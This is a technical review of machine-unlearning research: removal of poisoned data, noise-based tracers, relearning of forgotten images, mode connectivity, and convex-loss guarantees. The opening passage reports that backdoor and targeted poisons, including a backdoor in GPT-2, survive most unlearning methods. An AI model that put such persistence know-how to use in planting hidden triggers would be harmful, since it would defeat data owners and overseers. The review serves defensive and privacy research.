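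Fine-tuning was not similarly successful against the other poisons. It kept the network accurate but typically left the targeted poison working. Gradient ascent removed some of the targeted poison from ResNet-18 but lowered the network's accuracy by well over ten percentage points, and it brought no similar improvement on GPT-2. After EU-k, GPT-2 classified no reviews correctly, and the backdoor still worked every time. The evidence on targeted poison comes from fewer cases than the rest because the attack failed on 71% of the 100 images the researchers tried to target.

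Selective synaptic dampening failed at every setting Pawelczyk and colleagues tried. Earlier studies had found that it partly removes simpler backdoors, such as a pattern stamped on the training images. Pawelczyk and colleagues attributed the difference to their more adversarial poisons. Testing a method on one kind of poison therefore reveals little about how well it removes another.

### Random noise as a tracer

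The noise test needs only one trained network. A CIFAR-10 image x consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 32 × 32 pixels. The tester draws a list ξ of 3,072 random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, and trains the network on x + ξ instead of x. This ε is unrelated to the ε in (ε, δ)-unlearning.

After unlearning, the tester returns to the clean image and computes g, the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the pixels. It gives the direction in which small changes to the image would raise the loss fastest. The test statistic is

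I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

where ⟨g, ξ⟩ = Σⱼ gⱼξⱼ adds up the products of matching entries and ‖g‖ is the length of g.

Suppose first that the network never trained on the noisy image. Then g doesn't depend on ξ, and we can treat it as fixed. Each product gⱼξⱼ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance ε²gⱼ². The entries of ξ are independent, so the variances add, and the sum has variance ε²‖g‖². Dividing by ε‖g‖ leaves a standard bell curve:

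I ~ N(0, 1)

This holds for any network and any image.

If the network did train on x + ξ, its loss is probably lower there than at x, so g, which points towards higher loss, should tend to point away from ξ and make I negative. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the shift as positive, but their plots show a negative one, as this reasoning predicts. With 750 noisy images, the average of I was −0.346 before unlearning and −0.234 after noisy fine-tuning, compared with 0.013 for freshly drawn noise. By chance alone, the average would have a standard deviation of 1/√750, or about 0.037, so the average after unlearning was still more than six standard deviations from zero.

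U-LiRA needs hundreds of extra networks to estimate the distribution of an image's readings in networks that never trained on it. In the noise test, the tester made the noise and so can derive that distribution mathematically, and one network supplies 750 readings. The noise test takes about half a minute for ResNet-18, while preparing the poison that lowers accuracy takes about a week.

The signal from any single image is weak. A threshold on I that wrongly flags 1% of fresh noise catches only 2.8% of the noise that the network trained on. The table shows test accuracy and the percentage of trained-on noise caught after unlearning 750 images. Perfect unlearning would give 1%.

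| Method | Training noise caught (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 2.8 | 90.2 |
| CF-k | 2.7 | 90.2 |
| EU-k | 2.6 | 88.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4 | 85.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8 | 62.1 |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 1.5 | 87.3 |
| Retrained model | 1.0 | 89.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning had no measurable effect on the trace. Adding noise to the fine-tuning steps removed much of it and lowered accuracy by less than three points, the best trade-off in the table. The trade-off was worse on GPT-2, where the researchers added the tracer to the numbers that represent each word. With 2.5% of the reviews poisoned and a 10% false-positive rate, the test detected 14.3% of the poisoned reviews before unlearning, 13.0% after SCRUB and 11.0% after noisy fine-tuning. Both methods lowered accuracy by about seven points.

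A simple loss-threshold attack would have missed all this. At a 1% false-alarm rate it did no better than chance even before unlearning, so its equally poor result afterwards can't show whether the method worked. The noise test works only if the tester plants the noise before training. Researchers can therefore use it to compare methods in a laboratory, but not to check whether a company has removed someone's ordinary photograph.

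### Two explanations for the failures

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, so a method with a tenth of the training budget has too few steps to move them back. They also suggest that the poison moves the weights in directions that clean data hardly affects, so training on clean data doesn't undo the change.

They tested both ideas on simpler models whose loss has a single minimum. For the first, they trained a logistic regression on the features that a ResNet-18 computes from CIFAR-10 images. Removing 384 poisoned images moved the minimum much further than removing 384 random clean ones. For the second, they fitted a linear regression to 10,000 artificial data points with 1,000 coordinates each, then added 1,000 poisoned points. Gradient steps on the clean points were nearly at right angles to the direction that would have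 removed the poison. Only 50 of the coordinates varied much, which probably left many directions that the clean gradients barely affected. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism can occur, but not how common it is in practice. Large networks also have many directions in which the loss is nearly flat.

If distance is the problem, longer training should help, and it did for the poison that lowers accuracy. With 750 poisoned images, fine-tuning reached 83.7% accuracy after two passes and 87.7% after ten. Fine-tuning made no difference for the random noise, which fits the idea that direction is the problem, since longer training on clean data should then do little. But direction can't be the whole explanation, because gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB also failed, even though they use the poisoned examples themselves and so can move the weights in directions that training on clean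 data doesn't.

### Forgotten images that come back

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden traces by training the unlearned network further. Their forget set was the 500 least typical aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, which a network tends to misclassify unless it has trained on them. A ResNet-18 retrained without these pictures classified just under 50% of them correctly. SCRUB, random relabelling and Circuit Breakers (which pushes the network's internal representations of the forget set away from their old values) all lowered accuracy to about that level.

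The researchers then trained each network for ten more passes at a low learning rate, using only the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten aeroplanes. Accuracy on those aeroplanes rose to nearly 100% in the unlearned networks but was just under 50% in the retrained network.

A simple membership attack did not detect this. It was right 51.6% of the time on SCRUB's network and 52.2% of the time on the retrained one. An attacker would need the network's weights and the retain set to exploit the problem, but a company could also cause it by accident. If it honours a deletion request and then trains its model further on the remaining data as part of a routine update, it could undo the deletion without noticing.

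The retrained network received the same extra training as the others, but its accuracy didn't rise. The recovery in the other networks must therefore come from something they kept from the original training, rather than from getting better at recognising aeroplanes in general by training on the 4,500 still in the retain set. Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but a gap of about 50 points is unlikely to be due to chance. They also found a large gap when they chose 500 atypical images from all ten classes.

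The comparison works only because the pictures are unusual. When the forget set consisted of typical or randomly chosen aeroplanes, the retrained network classified nearly all of them correctly from the start. An unlearned network's return to 100% on such ordinary pictures is therefore expected, and the experiment can't show whether it comes from a hidden trace or from good generalisation.

Other relearning experiments also need a retrained network as a control. *UNO* (2025) tried to make image generators forget a class, then trained them for 50 steps on 20 examples of it. Compared with a retrained generator given the same training, every unlearned generator produced less of the forgotten class on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but more on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), after training on just five forget-set examples, networks that had unlearned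 with selective synaptic dampening reached 90% accuracy on new examples of the forgotten kind sooner than retrained networks did. The network unlearned with SCRUB recovered within four or five passes, but its accuracy on the retained classes was 0%, so its quick recovery means little.

The choice of images for the extra training also matters. When Siddiqui and colleagues trained SCRUB's network on CIFAR-10 test images instead of the retain set, performance on the forgotten aeroplanes recovered less. If the extra training only improved the network's general ability to recognise aeroplanes, the test images should have worked about as well as the retain set.

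### Which methods resisted

Plain fine-tuning on retained data failed to unlearn the atypical aeroplanes in the first place, so the question of recovery did not arise. Fine-tuning did better with weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights, or with a different penalty that pushes many weights towards zero. Two new methods did best. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retained data, while Weight Dist Reg fine-tunes with a term that rewards distance from the original weights. TAR, which other researchers designed to prevent relearning in language models, gave no protection here.

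The next table compares fine-tuning with weight decay and Weight Distortion after different amounts of unlearning. All figures are percentages, and "after recovery" means after ten more passes on the retain set.

| Method | Passes of unlearning | Forget-set accuracy | Forget-set accuracy after recovery | Test accuracy after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 |
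| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 10 | 94.5 | 99.3 | 93.4 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 100 | 41.8 | 66.1 | 92.8 |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5 | 61.1 | 90.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 10 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 89.9 |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 89.6 |

Weight decay needs about 100 passes to have much effect, a third of the 300 that the original training took. Weight Distortion needs only one, but it lowers test accuracy by about three points, and the network still recovers some of the forgotten aeroplanes. The most resistant methods generally had the lowest test accuracy. They can also be sensitive to their settings. Weight Dist Reg lost its resistance when the researchers reused its ResNet-18 settings on ResNet-34, a network about twice as large.

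*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) also found that the length of fine-tuning matters, though it tested forgetting of the rules of a grammar rather than particular examples. Fine-tuning soon stopped the model from using the deleted rules, but its internal representations of them faded much more slowly. Before they faded, the model could relearn most of the rules much faster than a randomly initialised network learned them. This advantage disappeared after long enough fine-tuning.

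Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report a better result for fine-tuning, which was the only approximate method that stayed close to retraining in their recovery test. Gradient ascent deviated significantly. But their forget set was a whole class of images that they had altered to make them hard to learn from, which is very different from a set of unusual aeroplanes.

### Distance and connected valleys

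Siddiqui and colleagues explain the differences between methods by how far each one moves the weights from the original model. SCRUB, random relabelling and Circuit Breakers moved them only a little, while the more resistant methods generally moved them further. A likely reason is that the original weights fit the retain set very well. When the weights are still close to the originals, the easiest way to reduce the loss on the retain set may be to return to them, which would also restore the old behaviour on the forget set.

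Siddiqui and colleagues used the distance between the unlearned and original models' weights to predict how easily the forgotten images return. Their result is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that the distance between unlearned and retrained weights is a poor measure of leftover influence, because the two distances are different. Distance alone doesn't prove that a particular memory is gone, since an engineer can move the weights a long way without removing it.

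Another way to compare two models is to check what lies between them on the loss surface. Let θ₀ be the original weights and θᵤ the unlearned ones. The points on the straight line between them are

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθᵤ

for t between 0 and 1. If the loss on the retain set stays low all the way along, the two models are linearly connected, which means roughly that they lie in the same valley. If it rises in the middle, there is a barrier.

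Siddiqui and colleagues found a high barrier between the original network and the retrained one, even though both had started from the same random weights. They found no barrier between the original and SCRUB's network, so SCRUB had apparently stayed in the original valley. The two fine-tuning methods with penalties produced barriers, but a barrier was a less reliable sign of resistance to recovery than how far the weights had moved. A third new method, which deliberately creates a barrier, moved the weights relatively little and resisted recovery less well than Weight Distortion.

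Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, applied the same idea mainly to language models. When they moved the weights in a straight line from an original model to an unlearned one, the model behaved much like the original for a large part of the way and showed strong forgetting only past some threshold. On a benchmark of news articles and books, the model first stopped repeating the forgotten text word for word and only later lost the ability to answer questions about it. The straight line isn't the route the unlearning method took, so this doesn't show what happens during training, but it suggests that a model can stop reciting a text well before it loses the content.

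Cheng and Amiri also followed straight lines between the weights of unlearned and retrained models. For most methods, measures of forgetting did not change smoothly along the line, even when general performance was similar at both ends. The exception was negative preference optimisation, which treats the forget-set text as answers to avoid. They conclude that most methods work by a different internal mechanism from retraining. That may be right, but two retrained networks can also lack a smooth path between them, so the lack of one doesn't by itself prove that unlearning has failed.

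Most of the paths joined two unlearned versions of the same original model, and these paths were often smooth. Some smooth paths joined two models that had both unlearned badly. On one path, scores for memorisation and general knowledge barely changed, while a measure of privacy leakage, for which zero is ideal, swung between −100 and +100. Two models joined by a smooth path can therefore differ greatly in how much they leak about the forget set.

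Staying in a connected valley doesn't make recovery inevitable either. In a test on removing cybersecurity knowledge, which is a capability rather than a set of examples, Cheng and Amiri averaged the weights of several models along one of these paths. The averaged model withstood further training on ordinary Wikipedia text much better than a model from the standard method.

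## Why does gradient descent on retained data work for strongly convex losses?

Fine-tuning on retained data often leaves the forget set's influence in a deep network, but it provably removes that influence when the loss is strongly convex. In that case, the retrained model is a single point close to the original model, gradient descent approaches that point at a known rate, and a little random noise hides the remaining distance. Neel and colleagues used these facts to build Descent-to-Delete, an (ε, δ)-unlearning algorithm that covers models such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

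### The minimum barely moves

The average of 10,000 numbers minimizes the sum of squared distances to them, which is a strongly convex loss. Deleting ten numbers, each within 1 of the average, moves the average by at most 10/9,990, or about 0.001.

The general argument is similar. Suppose that someone deletes m of n training examples. Let θ₀ be the minimum of the average loss on all n examples and θ_R the minimum on the n − m that remain. Two constants matter. No single example's gradient is longer than G, and the loss curves upward by at least μ in every direction. (The earlier definition of strong convexity used the letter m for this curvature, but here m counts deleted examples.)

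As in the earlier CIFAR-10 case, the gradients of all n examples cancel at θ₀:

(n − m) ∇L(θ₀; R) + m ∇L(θ₀; F) = 0

The forget-set gradient is an average of gradients no longer than G, so

‖∇L(θ₀; R)‖ = m/(n − m) · ‖∇L(θ₀; F)‖ ≤ mG/(n − m)

The retain-set loss is therefore nearly flat at the original model. In a bowl, a gentle slope means that the bottom is near, because the slope grows by at least μ for each unit of distance from the bottom:

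μ ‖θ₀ − θ_R‖ ≤ ‖∇L(θ₀; R)‖

Combining the two inequalities gives

‖θ₀ − θ_R‖ ≤ mG / (μ(n − m))

With n = 10,000, m = 10, G = 1 and μ = 0.1, the minimum moves by at most about 0.01. This is ten times the limit for the average, because this loss may curve only a tenth as much. As μ approaches zero, the bound grows without limit and becomes useless.

*Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2026) proves a sharper version of the bound that replaces G with the actual length of the forget-set gradient. Examples that the original model fits well have short gradients, so deleting them moves the minimum less.

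### Each step closes a fixed share of the gap

Let K be the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. If each step uses the gradient of the whole retain set and a learning rate of 2/(K + μ), then after T steps from θ₀

‖θ_T − θ_R‖ ≤ ((K − μ)/(K + μ))^T · ‖θ₀ − θ_R‖

The factor is easiest to understand for a quadratic loss. In a direction with curvature c, the slope at distance r from the minimum is cr, so a step with learning rate η changes the distance from r to (1 − ηc)r. At the learning rate above, a step in the shallowest direction leaves (K − μ)/(K + μ) of the distance. In the steepest direction, the step overshoots the minimum by the same fraction. In directions with curvature between these two extremes, the remaining fraction is smaller.

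With K = 1 and μ = 0.1, the factor is 0.9/1.1, or 0.818. After 23 steps, the distance to the retrained minimum is 0.818²³, or about a hundredth, of its initial value. The model is then within about 0.0001 of that minimum.

Retraining converges at the same rate but usually starts further from the minimum. Starting at distance 10, it would need 58 steps to get equally close, so unlearning saves about 60% of the computation. But Mu and Klabjan (2026) point out in *Descend or Rewind?* that if a fresh start is close enough to the minimum, descent from the original model may not be faster than retraining.

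### Noise hides what is left

Being close to the retrained model isn't enough to guarantee removal. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a linear regression in which each training example has its own coordinate. The weight on a coordinate is zero unless the matching example was in the training data. If unlearning shrinks that weight to 0.0001 instead of zero, anyone who sees the weight can tell that the example was in the training data.

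To prevent this, the operator of Descent-to-Delete adds a random number to every weight before publishing the model. The numbers come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The possible published models then form a cloud around the unlearned weights, and retraining followed by the same noise produces a cloud of the same shape around the retrained weights. If the two centres are at most Δ apart, Neel and colleagues' proof gives (ε, δ)-unlearning with

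ε = Δ²/(2σ²) + (Δ/σ) √(2 ln(1/δ))

In the example, Δ is 0.0001. With σ = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives ε = 0.005 + 0.480, which is just under 0.5. Any property of the published model is therefore at most about 1.65 times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, or the other way round, apart from the slack of 0.00001. (This assumes that retraining reaches its minimum exactly. If it also stops 0.0001 away, Δ could be 0.0002 and the noise would have to double.)

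The guarantee compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has received the same noise. Without noise, the retrained model would be a single point, and an observer could easily distinguish it from the noisy unlearned model. The operator therefore has to add noise, and lose some accuracy, even after retraining from scratch.

The increase in loss caused by the noise grows with the number of weights, d, and is at most Kdσ²/2 on average. For a model with 1,000 weights, this limit is 0.0005, which hardly matters. For 11 million weights, about as many as in ResNet-18, it is 5.5, more than twice the loss of a classifier that guesses among ten classes at random. But if the loss is strongly convex, another 23 steps would bring the model a hundred times closer to the retrained minimum. The noise could then be a hundred times smaller, which would reduce the limit by a factor of 10,000, to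 0.00055.

### What Descent-to-Delete assumes

Neel and colleagues assume that the loss on every example is strongly convex, with bounded gradients and bounded curvature. A strongly convex loss gets steeper without limit as the weights move away from its minimum, so its gradients are bounded only if the weights stay within a bounded region. Whenever a step takes the weights outside this region, the algorithm moves them back to the nearest point in the region. According to Van Waerebeke and colleagues, the region can be at most 4G/μ across, which is 40 in the example. Neel and colleagues also assume that the data set never shrinks below half its original size.

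Under these conditions, the algorithm can handle any number of deletion requests without its errors building up. Suppose that each new batch of ten deletions moves the minimum by 0.01 and the operator then runs 23 steps of gradient descent. If the model was a distance e from the old minimum, it ends at most 0.0099 × (e + 0.01) from the new one. Over repeated batches, this bound settles at about 0.0001.

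The operator has to keep a private copy of the model without noise and start each update from it. That copy doesn't satisfy the guarantee, so anyone who stole it might learn about deleted examples. In a stricter version, which Neel and colleagues call perfect unlearning, the operator keeps only the noisy published model. Each update then needs extra steps to recover from the noise.

If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the operator can make it strongly convex by adding the penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖². A larger μ reduces the noise required, but also pulls the model away from the weights that fit the data best. Neel and colleagues had no useful version of perfect unlearning for this case.

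### One Newton step instead of many gradient steps

Guo and colleagues' method usually needs only one step. A Newton step uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Let g be the sum of the gradients of the deleted examples at the original weights, including their share of the penalty on large weights. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the summed loss on the retained examples. The new weights are

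θ₀ + H⁻¹g

Like gradient ascent, this step uses the direction that increases the loss on the forget set. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the step longer in directions where the retained loss plus the penalty has low curvature, and shorter where the curvature is high. For linear regression with squared error, the loss is quadratic, so the step lands exactly on the retrained minimum and no noise is needed.

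For logistic regression, the curvature changes along the way and the step misses slightly. Guo and colleagues bound the error for linear models with a convex loss, bounded gradients, a second derivative that can't change too quickly, inputs of length at most 1 and a penalty of strength λ. For logistic regression, the gradient that remains after the step is at most m²/(λ²(n − m)). The summed loss has curvature of at least λ(n − m), so the distance to the retrained minimum is at most

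m² / (λ³(n − m)²)

With λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, removing ten examples in one step ends within 0.001 of the target. Removing them one at a time, in ten steps, ends within about 0.0001, roughly as close as 23 steps of gradient descent came in the earlier example.

Guo and colleagues add noise to the training loss before any deletion request, rather than to the trained weights afterward. The size of the noise determines the limit on total error. Errors from successive removals add up, and when their computed bound exceeds the limit, the operator has to retrain.

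In a test on distinguishing handwritten 3s from 8s, a removal took 0.04 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for training. Removing oddly shaped digits required the largest updates, while removing typical ones required hardly any change. In another test, Guo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features that a deep network computed from a million photographs of scenes. With enough noise and regularisation to allow more than 10,000 removals before retraining, accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for ordinary training. The guarantee covers the whole system only because the deep network was trained on public images that nobody would ask to delete.

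A Newton step is impractical for all the weights of a deep network because it requires inverting the Hessian, which has about 120 trillion entries for a network with 11 million weights. The step can also be inaccurate when there are about as many weights as examples. According to *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), if the number of weights p and the number of examples grow in proportion, the error for penalised logistic regression shrinks as p^(−0.5) after one step and as p^(−1.5) after two. Making the problem a hundred times larger therefore reduces the first error tenfold and the second a thousandfold.

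### A guarantee can still be slow

Georgiev and colleagues studied a case in which gradient descent is certain to succeed but can take a long time. Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimising

Σᵢ (θ·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

The toy example mentioned earlier has 100 random data points and 400 weights. The model was fitted with penalty strength λ = 4, followed by an attempt to unlearn five of the points. The squared error alone is flat in at least 300 directions, so only the penalty makes the loss strongly convex.

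The span of the retain set contains every direction formed by adding multiples of the 95 retained inputs. Moving the weights at right angles to this span doesn't change the model's predictions on the retained points, so only the penalty contributes to the gradient in those directions.

Georgiev and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact distance from the target after t steps. If X_R is the matrix whose rows are the retained inputs and I is the identity matrix, their result simplifies to

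θ_t − θ_R = [(1 − 2ηλ) I − 2η X_RᵀX_R]^t (θ₀ − θ_R)

Outside the span, the term with X_R disappears and each step multiplies the distance by 1 − 2ηλ, so progress is slow when the penalty λ is small. The learning rate η can't be raised much to compensate, because the model would overshoot in the steep directions inside the span.

Almost all of the necessary movement was in these slow directions. The span contained 24% of the mass of the five forgotten inputs, but less than 0.01% of the mass of the update from the original to the retrained model. This is because the Newton formula divides the part of the update outside the span by λ, which is 4, and the part inside by λ plus the curvature from the retained points, a total of roughly 110 to 890 for random data of this size. The retained points strongly constrain the weights within their span, so the forgotten points had mostly affected the weights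 outside it.

By a rough calculation, each step at the best fixed learning rate closes about 0.9% of the remaining gap outside the span, so reducing the gap a hundredfold takes about 510 steps. With λ = 400, it takes seven or eight steps.

The experiment showed the same pattern. With λ = 4, plain descent converged slowly. Descent-ascent at first moved quickly towards the retrained model, because the forget-set gradient points partly outside the span, but then overshot it and diverged. At the retrained model, the retain-set gradient is zero but the forget-set gradient usually isn't, so the combined rule keeps changing the weights. In a convex problem, an engineer can reduce this risk by monitoring the retain-set gradient and stopping when it is close to zero. Georgiev and colleagues see no obvious way to do the same for a deep network.

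With λ = 400, plain descent did well, while descent-ascent again progressed quickly at first and then diverged. But a strong penalty also changes the model the operator is trying to reach. For these data, λ = 4 gives the lowest expected prediction error, so a penalty a hundred times as strong makes unlearning faster but produces a worse model.

Georgiev and colleagues also tried oracle matching, which trains the model to reproduce the retrained model's predictions. It requires those predictions in advance, so they used it only to show what slows descent down. With λ = 4, matching on all 100 points, including the forgotten ones, was much faster than plain descent, while matching on only the 95 retained points made almost no progress. With λ = 400, plain descent was slightly faster than oracle matching.

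These results are for steps that use all the data, and descent is slower still with small random batches. Georgiev and colleagues prove in their second theorem that even at the best fixed learning rate for t steps, the expected squared distance can't shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t². At the retrained minimum, the individual examples' gradients cancel only on average, so each batch pushes the weights slightly away. In oracle matching, every example's gradient is zero at the target, so the distance keeps shrinking by a fixed factor. Small batches also removed the advantage of the strong penalty, because descent then needed a learning rate about 100 times smaller to stay stable.

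Van Waerebeke and colleagues cite a related result that, when the required error is very low, no gradient method that ignores the forget set can beat retraining by more than a constant factor on the hardest strongly convex losses. They also tested several methods on logistic regression, each with a compute budget equal to five passes over the data. Under the U-LiRA attack, fine-tuning without noise leaked the most, especially for small forget sets. The differences were modest, since the attack's accuracy stayed close to 50% for most methods. Still, a strongly convex loss doesn't guarantee privacy if the operator skips the noise or takes too few steps.

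### Which assumptions a deep network breaks

Deep networks break nearly every condition behind these results:

- **A single minimum.** An overparameterised network has many, and descent can stop at one that still fits the forget set.
- **Curvature in every direction.** A network's loss has flat directions and directions that curve downward. There is then no positive μ to put into the bound on how far the minimum moves. A penalty on large weights adds some curvature, but not necessarily enough to turn the whole surface into a bowl.
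- **Nearby solutions.** Mu and Klabjan compare training with and without the forget set from the same starting weights. For strongly convex losses, the two paths stay close together. For merely convex losses, the gap can grow in proportion to the number of steps, and for non-convex ones it can grow exponentially.
- **Known constants.** The operator needs G, K and μ to choose the amount of noise. Van Waerebeke and colleagues note that computing G is generally intractable for neural networks.
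- **Full gradients from an exact minimum.** Engineers train networks on small batches and usually stop before reaching a minimum. Mu and Klabjan prove a guarantee for small-batch descent on strongly convex losses, but the noise has to cover an extra error that depends on the learning rate and doesn't disappear with more steps.

Some methods give noise-based guarantees for networks, but they need other assumptions or changes to training and often lower accuracy. Without such changes, descent on the retain set may do very little. When Mu and Klabjan applied it to a ResNet-18 that classified faces by gender, the weights and the accuracy on the forget set hardly changed. The network seemed stuck at a stationary point, where the retain-set gradient is close to zero, so its steps are tiny.

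## Why does fine-tuning on retained data leave a large network's memory of the forget set in place?

Fine-tuning changes a weight only if the retain-set loss has a nonzero gradient with respect to that weight. A large network usually fits the retain set by the end of its original training, so the gradient is close to zero for every weight, including those that encode the forget set.

For an image classifier, the usual loss on one image is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Raising the score for that class lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p, and this rate sets how strongly training on the image pushes the score up. The rate is 0.9 when p = 0.1 but only 0.001 when p = 0.999. After training, p is close to 1 for most retained images, so fine-tuning on them pushes their scores up very weakly.

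With a strongly convex loss, removing the forget set generally leaves a nonzero gradient, and gradient descent then leads to the retrained model. An overparameterised model that fits every example exactly has no gradient to follow, because each example's gradient is already zero. Georgiev and colleagues note that the loss and the training data don't fully determine a deep network. Once training has minimised the loss on the forget set, descent on the retain set barely changes the network's predictions on the forget set.

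### A model with two weights

For example, a model might multiply two inputs by two weights and add the results. It is trained on a retained point with inputs (1, 0) and label 1, and a forgotten point with inputs (1, 1) and label 3. Only the weights (1, 2) fit both.

The squared error on the retained point is (θ₁ − 1)², and its gradient is

(2(θ₁ − 1), 0)

At the original weights, both entries of the gradient on the retained data are zero. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the weights at (1, 2) however long it runs, and the model still predicts 3 for the forgotten point. Retraining from (0, 0) raises the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at 0, so the retrained model predicts 1 for that point.

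Stopping the original training early wouldn't help much. If it had stopped at (1.12, 1.8), fine-tuning would bring the first weight back to 1 but leave the second at 1.8. The retain-set loss is a valley whose flat floor consists of all pairs (1, θ₂), and the gradient along the floor is zero, so descent doesn't move the weights in that direction.

Suppose retraining also starts from random weights, with the second weight drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on the retained point never changes the second weight, so the retrained models' predictions for the forgotten point have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Only about 2.3% of these models predict 3 or more. The fine-tuned model always predicts 3, because the original training brings the second weight to 2 from any start.

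Weight decay acts along the flat floor, but slowly. With the penalty 0.01(θ₁² + θ₂²) and a step size of 0.01, each step multiplies the second weight by 1 − 0.0002, so the weight takes about 3,466 steps to halve and about 23,000 to shrink to a hundredth. (Some training software defines a weight decay of 0.01 as multiplication by 1 − 0.0001, which doubles both figures.) With batches of 500 images, 3,466 steps would be about 35 passes over CIFAR-10, more than the 24 passes Georgiev and colleagues used to train their network. Their ridge regression was slow for the same reason, since only the penalty acted outside the span of the retained inputs.

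### The general result for linear regression

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, prove that fine-tuning fails in the same way for linear regression with more weights than examples. They compare three sets of weights:

- The original weights w_o are the shortest weight vector that fits all the training data.
- The fine-tuned weights w_t are the closest ones to w_o that fit the retained examples used for fine-tuning.
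- The retrained weights w_g are the shortest weight vector that fits the whole retain set.

These are the points that gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero for w_o and w_g, and from w_o for w_t.

Their first theorem covers separate features, where no input feature is active in both the retain set and the forget set. The fine-tuned model then has zero loss on both sets. The retrained model also has zero loss on the retain set, but its loss on the forget set simplifies to

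(1/|F|) Σ yᵢ², summed over the forgotten examples

This is the loss of a model that predicts zero for every forgotten example. Retraining never moves the weights those examples use, so those weights stay at zero.

The second theorem covers the case where the two sets share some features, as real images do. The fine-tuned model still has zero loss on both sets, while the retrained model can use the shared features to partially predict the forgotten examples. In the two-weight model, the first input is shared and the second is active only in the forgotten point, so the retrained model predicts 1 instead of 3 for that point, with a loss of 4.

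The proof relies on a projection. Let P_t be the matrix that keeps the part of a weight vector inside the span of the fine-tuning inputs and removes the rest. Every gradient step is a combination of those inputs, so fine-tuning can change only the part inside the span. If w* denotes the true weights that generated the labels, then

w_t = (I − P_t) w_o + P_t w*

The first term is the part of the weights that fine-tuning can't change, and the second is the part that the fine-tuning data determine. Because w_o already fits those data, P_t w_o = P_t w*, so the two terms add up to w_o. Fine-tuning therefore returns exactly the model it started from, which is why Ding and colleagues propose masking the forget-set component of the weights before fine-tuning.

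The original weights already meet every requirement of the fine-tuning problem, so fine-tuning, which finds the solution closest to them, leaves them unchanged however the features overlap. Overlap affects only the retrained model, and therefore the size of the error that fine-tuning leaves. Ding and colleagues checked this on 40 artificial examples, ten of which were to be forgotten. The fine-tuned model's loss on those ten stayed at zero whether they used one retained example or 29.

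### Deleting a class from CIFAR-10

Ding and colleagues also tested ResNet-18. They trained it for 182 passes, then fine-tuned it on the retain set for ten passes at a learning rate of 0.01. The fine-tuning took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 82 minutes for retraining. The table gives accuracy on the forget set, in per cent.

| Forget set | Fine-tuned network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
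| One class of CIFAR-10 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Random CIFAR-10 images | 99.8 | 94.2 |
| One class of CIFAR-100 | 88.0 | 0.0 |
| Random CIFAR-100 images | 99.9 | 75.3 |

The fine-tuned network still correctly classified about 92% of images from the deleted CIFAR-10 class, while the retrained network correctly classified none. The gap was much smaller for random CIFAR-10 images, because the retrained network also classified most of those correctly. It was wider again on CIFAR-100, where networks generalise less well.

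The paper prints two conflicting versions of the CIFAR-10 class-deletion results. One gives the fine-tuned network an accuracy of 40.76% on the retain set and a score of 99.92% on a membership attack, while the other swaps these figures. The second version must be right, because the network classified 94.4% of new test images correctly and can hardly have failed on most of the images it had just trained on. The attack therefore labelled about 41% of the deleted images as unseen, compared with 100% for the retrained network. The mix-up doesn't affect the forget-set accuracy of 91.6%.

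The theorems predict that fine-tuning changes nothing, but here it probably lowered the network's accuracy on the deleted class by several points. A real classifier's loss never reaches exactly zero. Whenever the network assigns a retained image a small probability of belonging to the deleted class, training slightly lowers that class's score. Ten passes of these small reductions were far too few to remove the class.

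### What should count as success?

Theory for strongly convex losses can define success as reaching the minimum of the retain-set loss. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) points out that an overparameterised model may have many such minima. The original model can be one of them, in which case leaving it unchanged would count as perfect unlearning under this definition. In the two-weight example, (1, 2) has zero loss on the retained point, and so do (1, 0) and (1, −50).

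When a network fits its training data exactly, the forget-set gradient is also zero, so gradient ascent would not change the weights either. In practice the fit is never quite exact, so ascent can increase a tiny forget-set gradient with each step, whereas descent on the retained data shrinks a gradient that is already tiny.

*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* proposes a stricter target, the least complex model that fits the retain set. If C(θ) measures complexity, the target is the solution of

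minimise C(θ), subject to L(θ; R) being as low as possible

For a linear model, C can be the squared length of the weight vector. The solution is then the projection of the original weights onto the span of the retained inputs, which turns (1, 2) into (1, 0). Descent on the retain set does not make this correction, and in the paper's experiments the models produced by descent methods stayed near the original.

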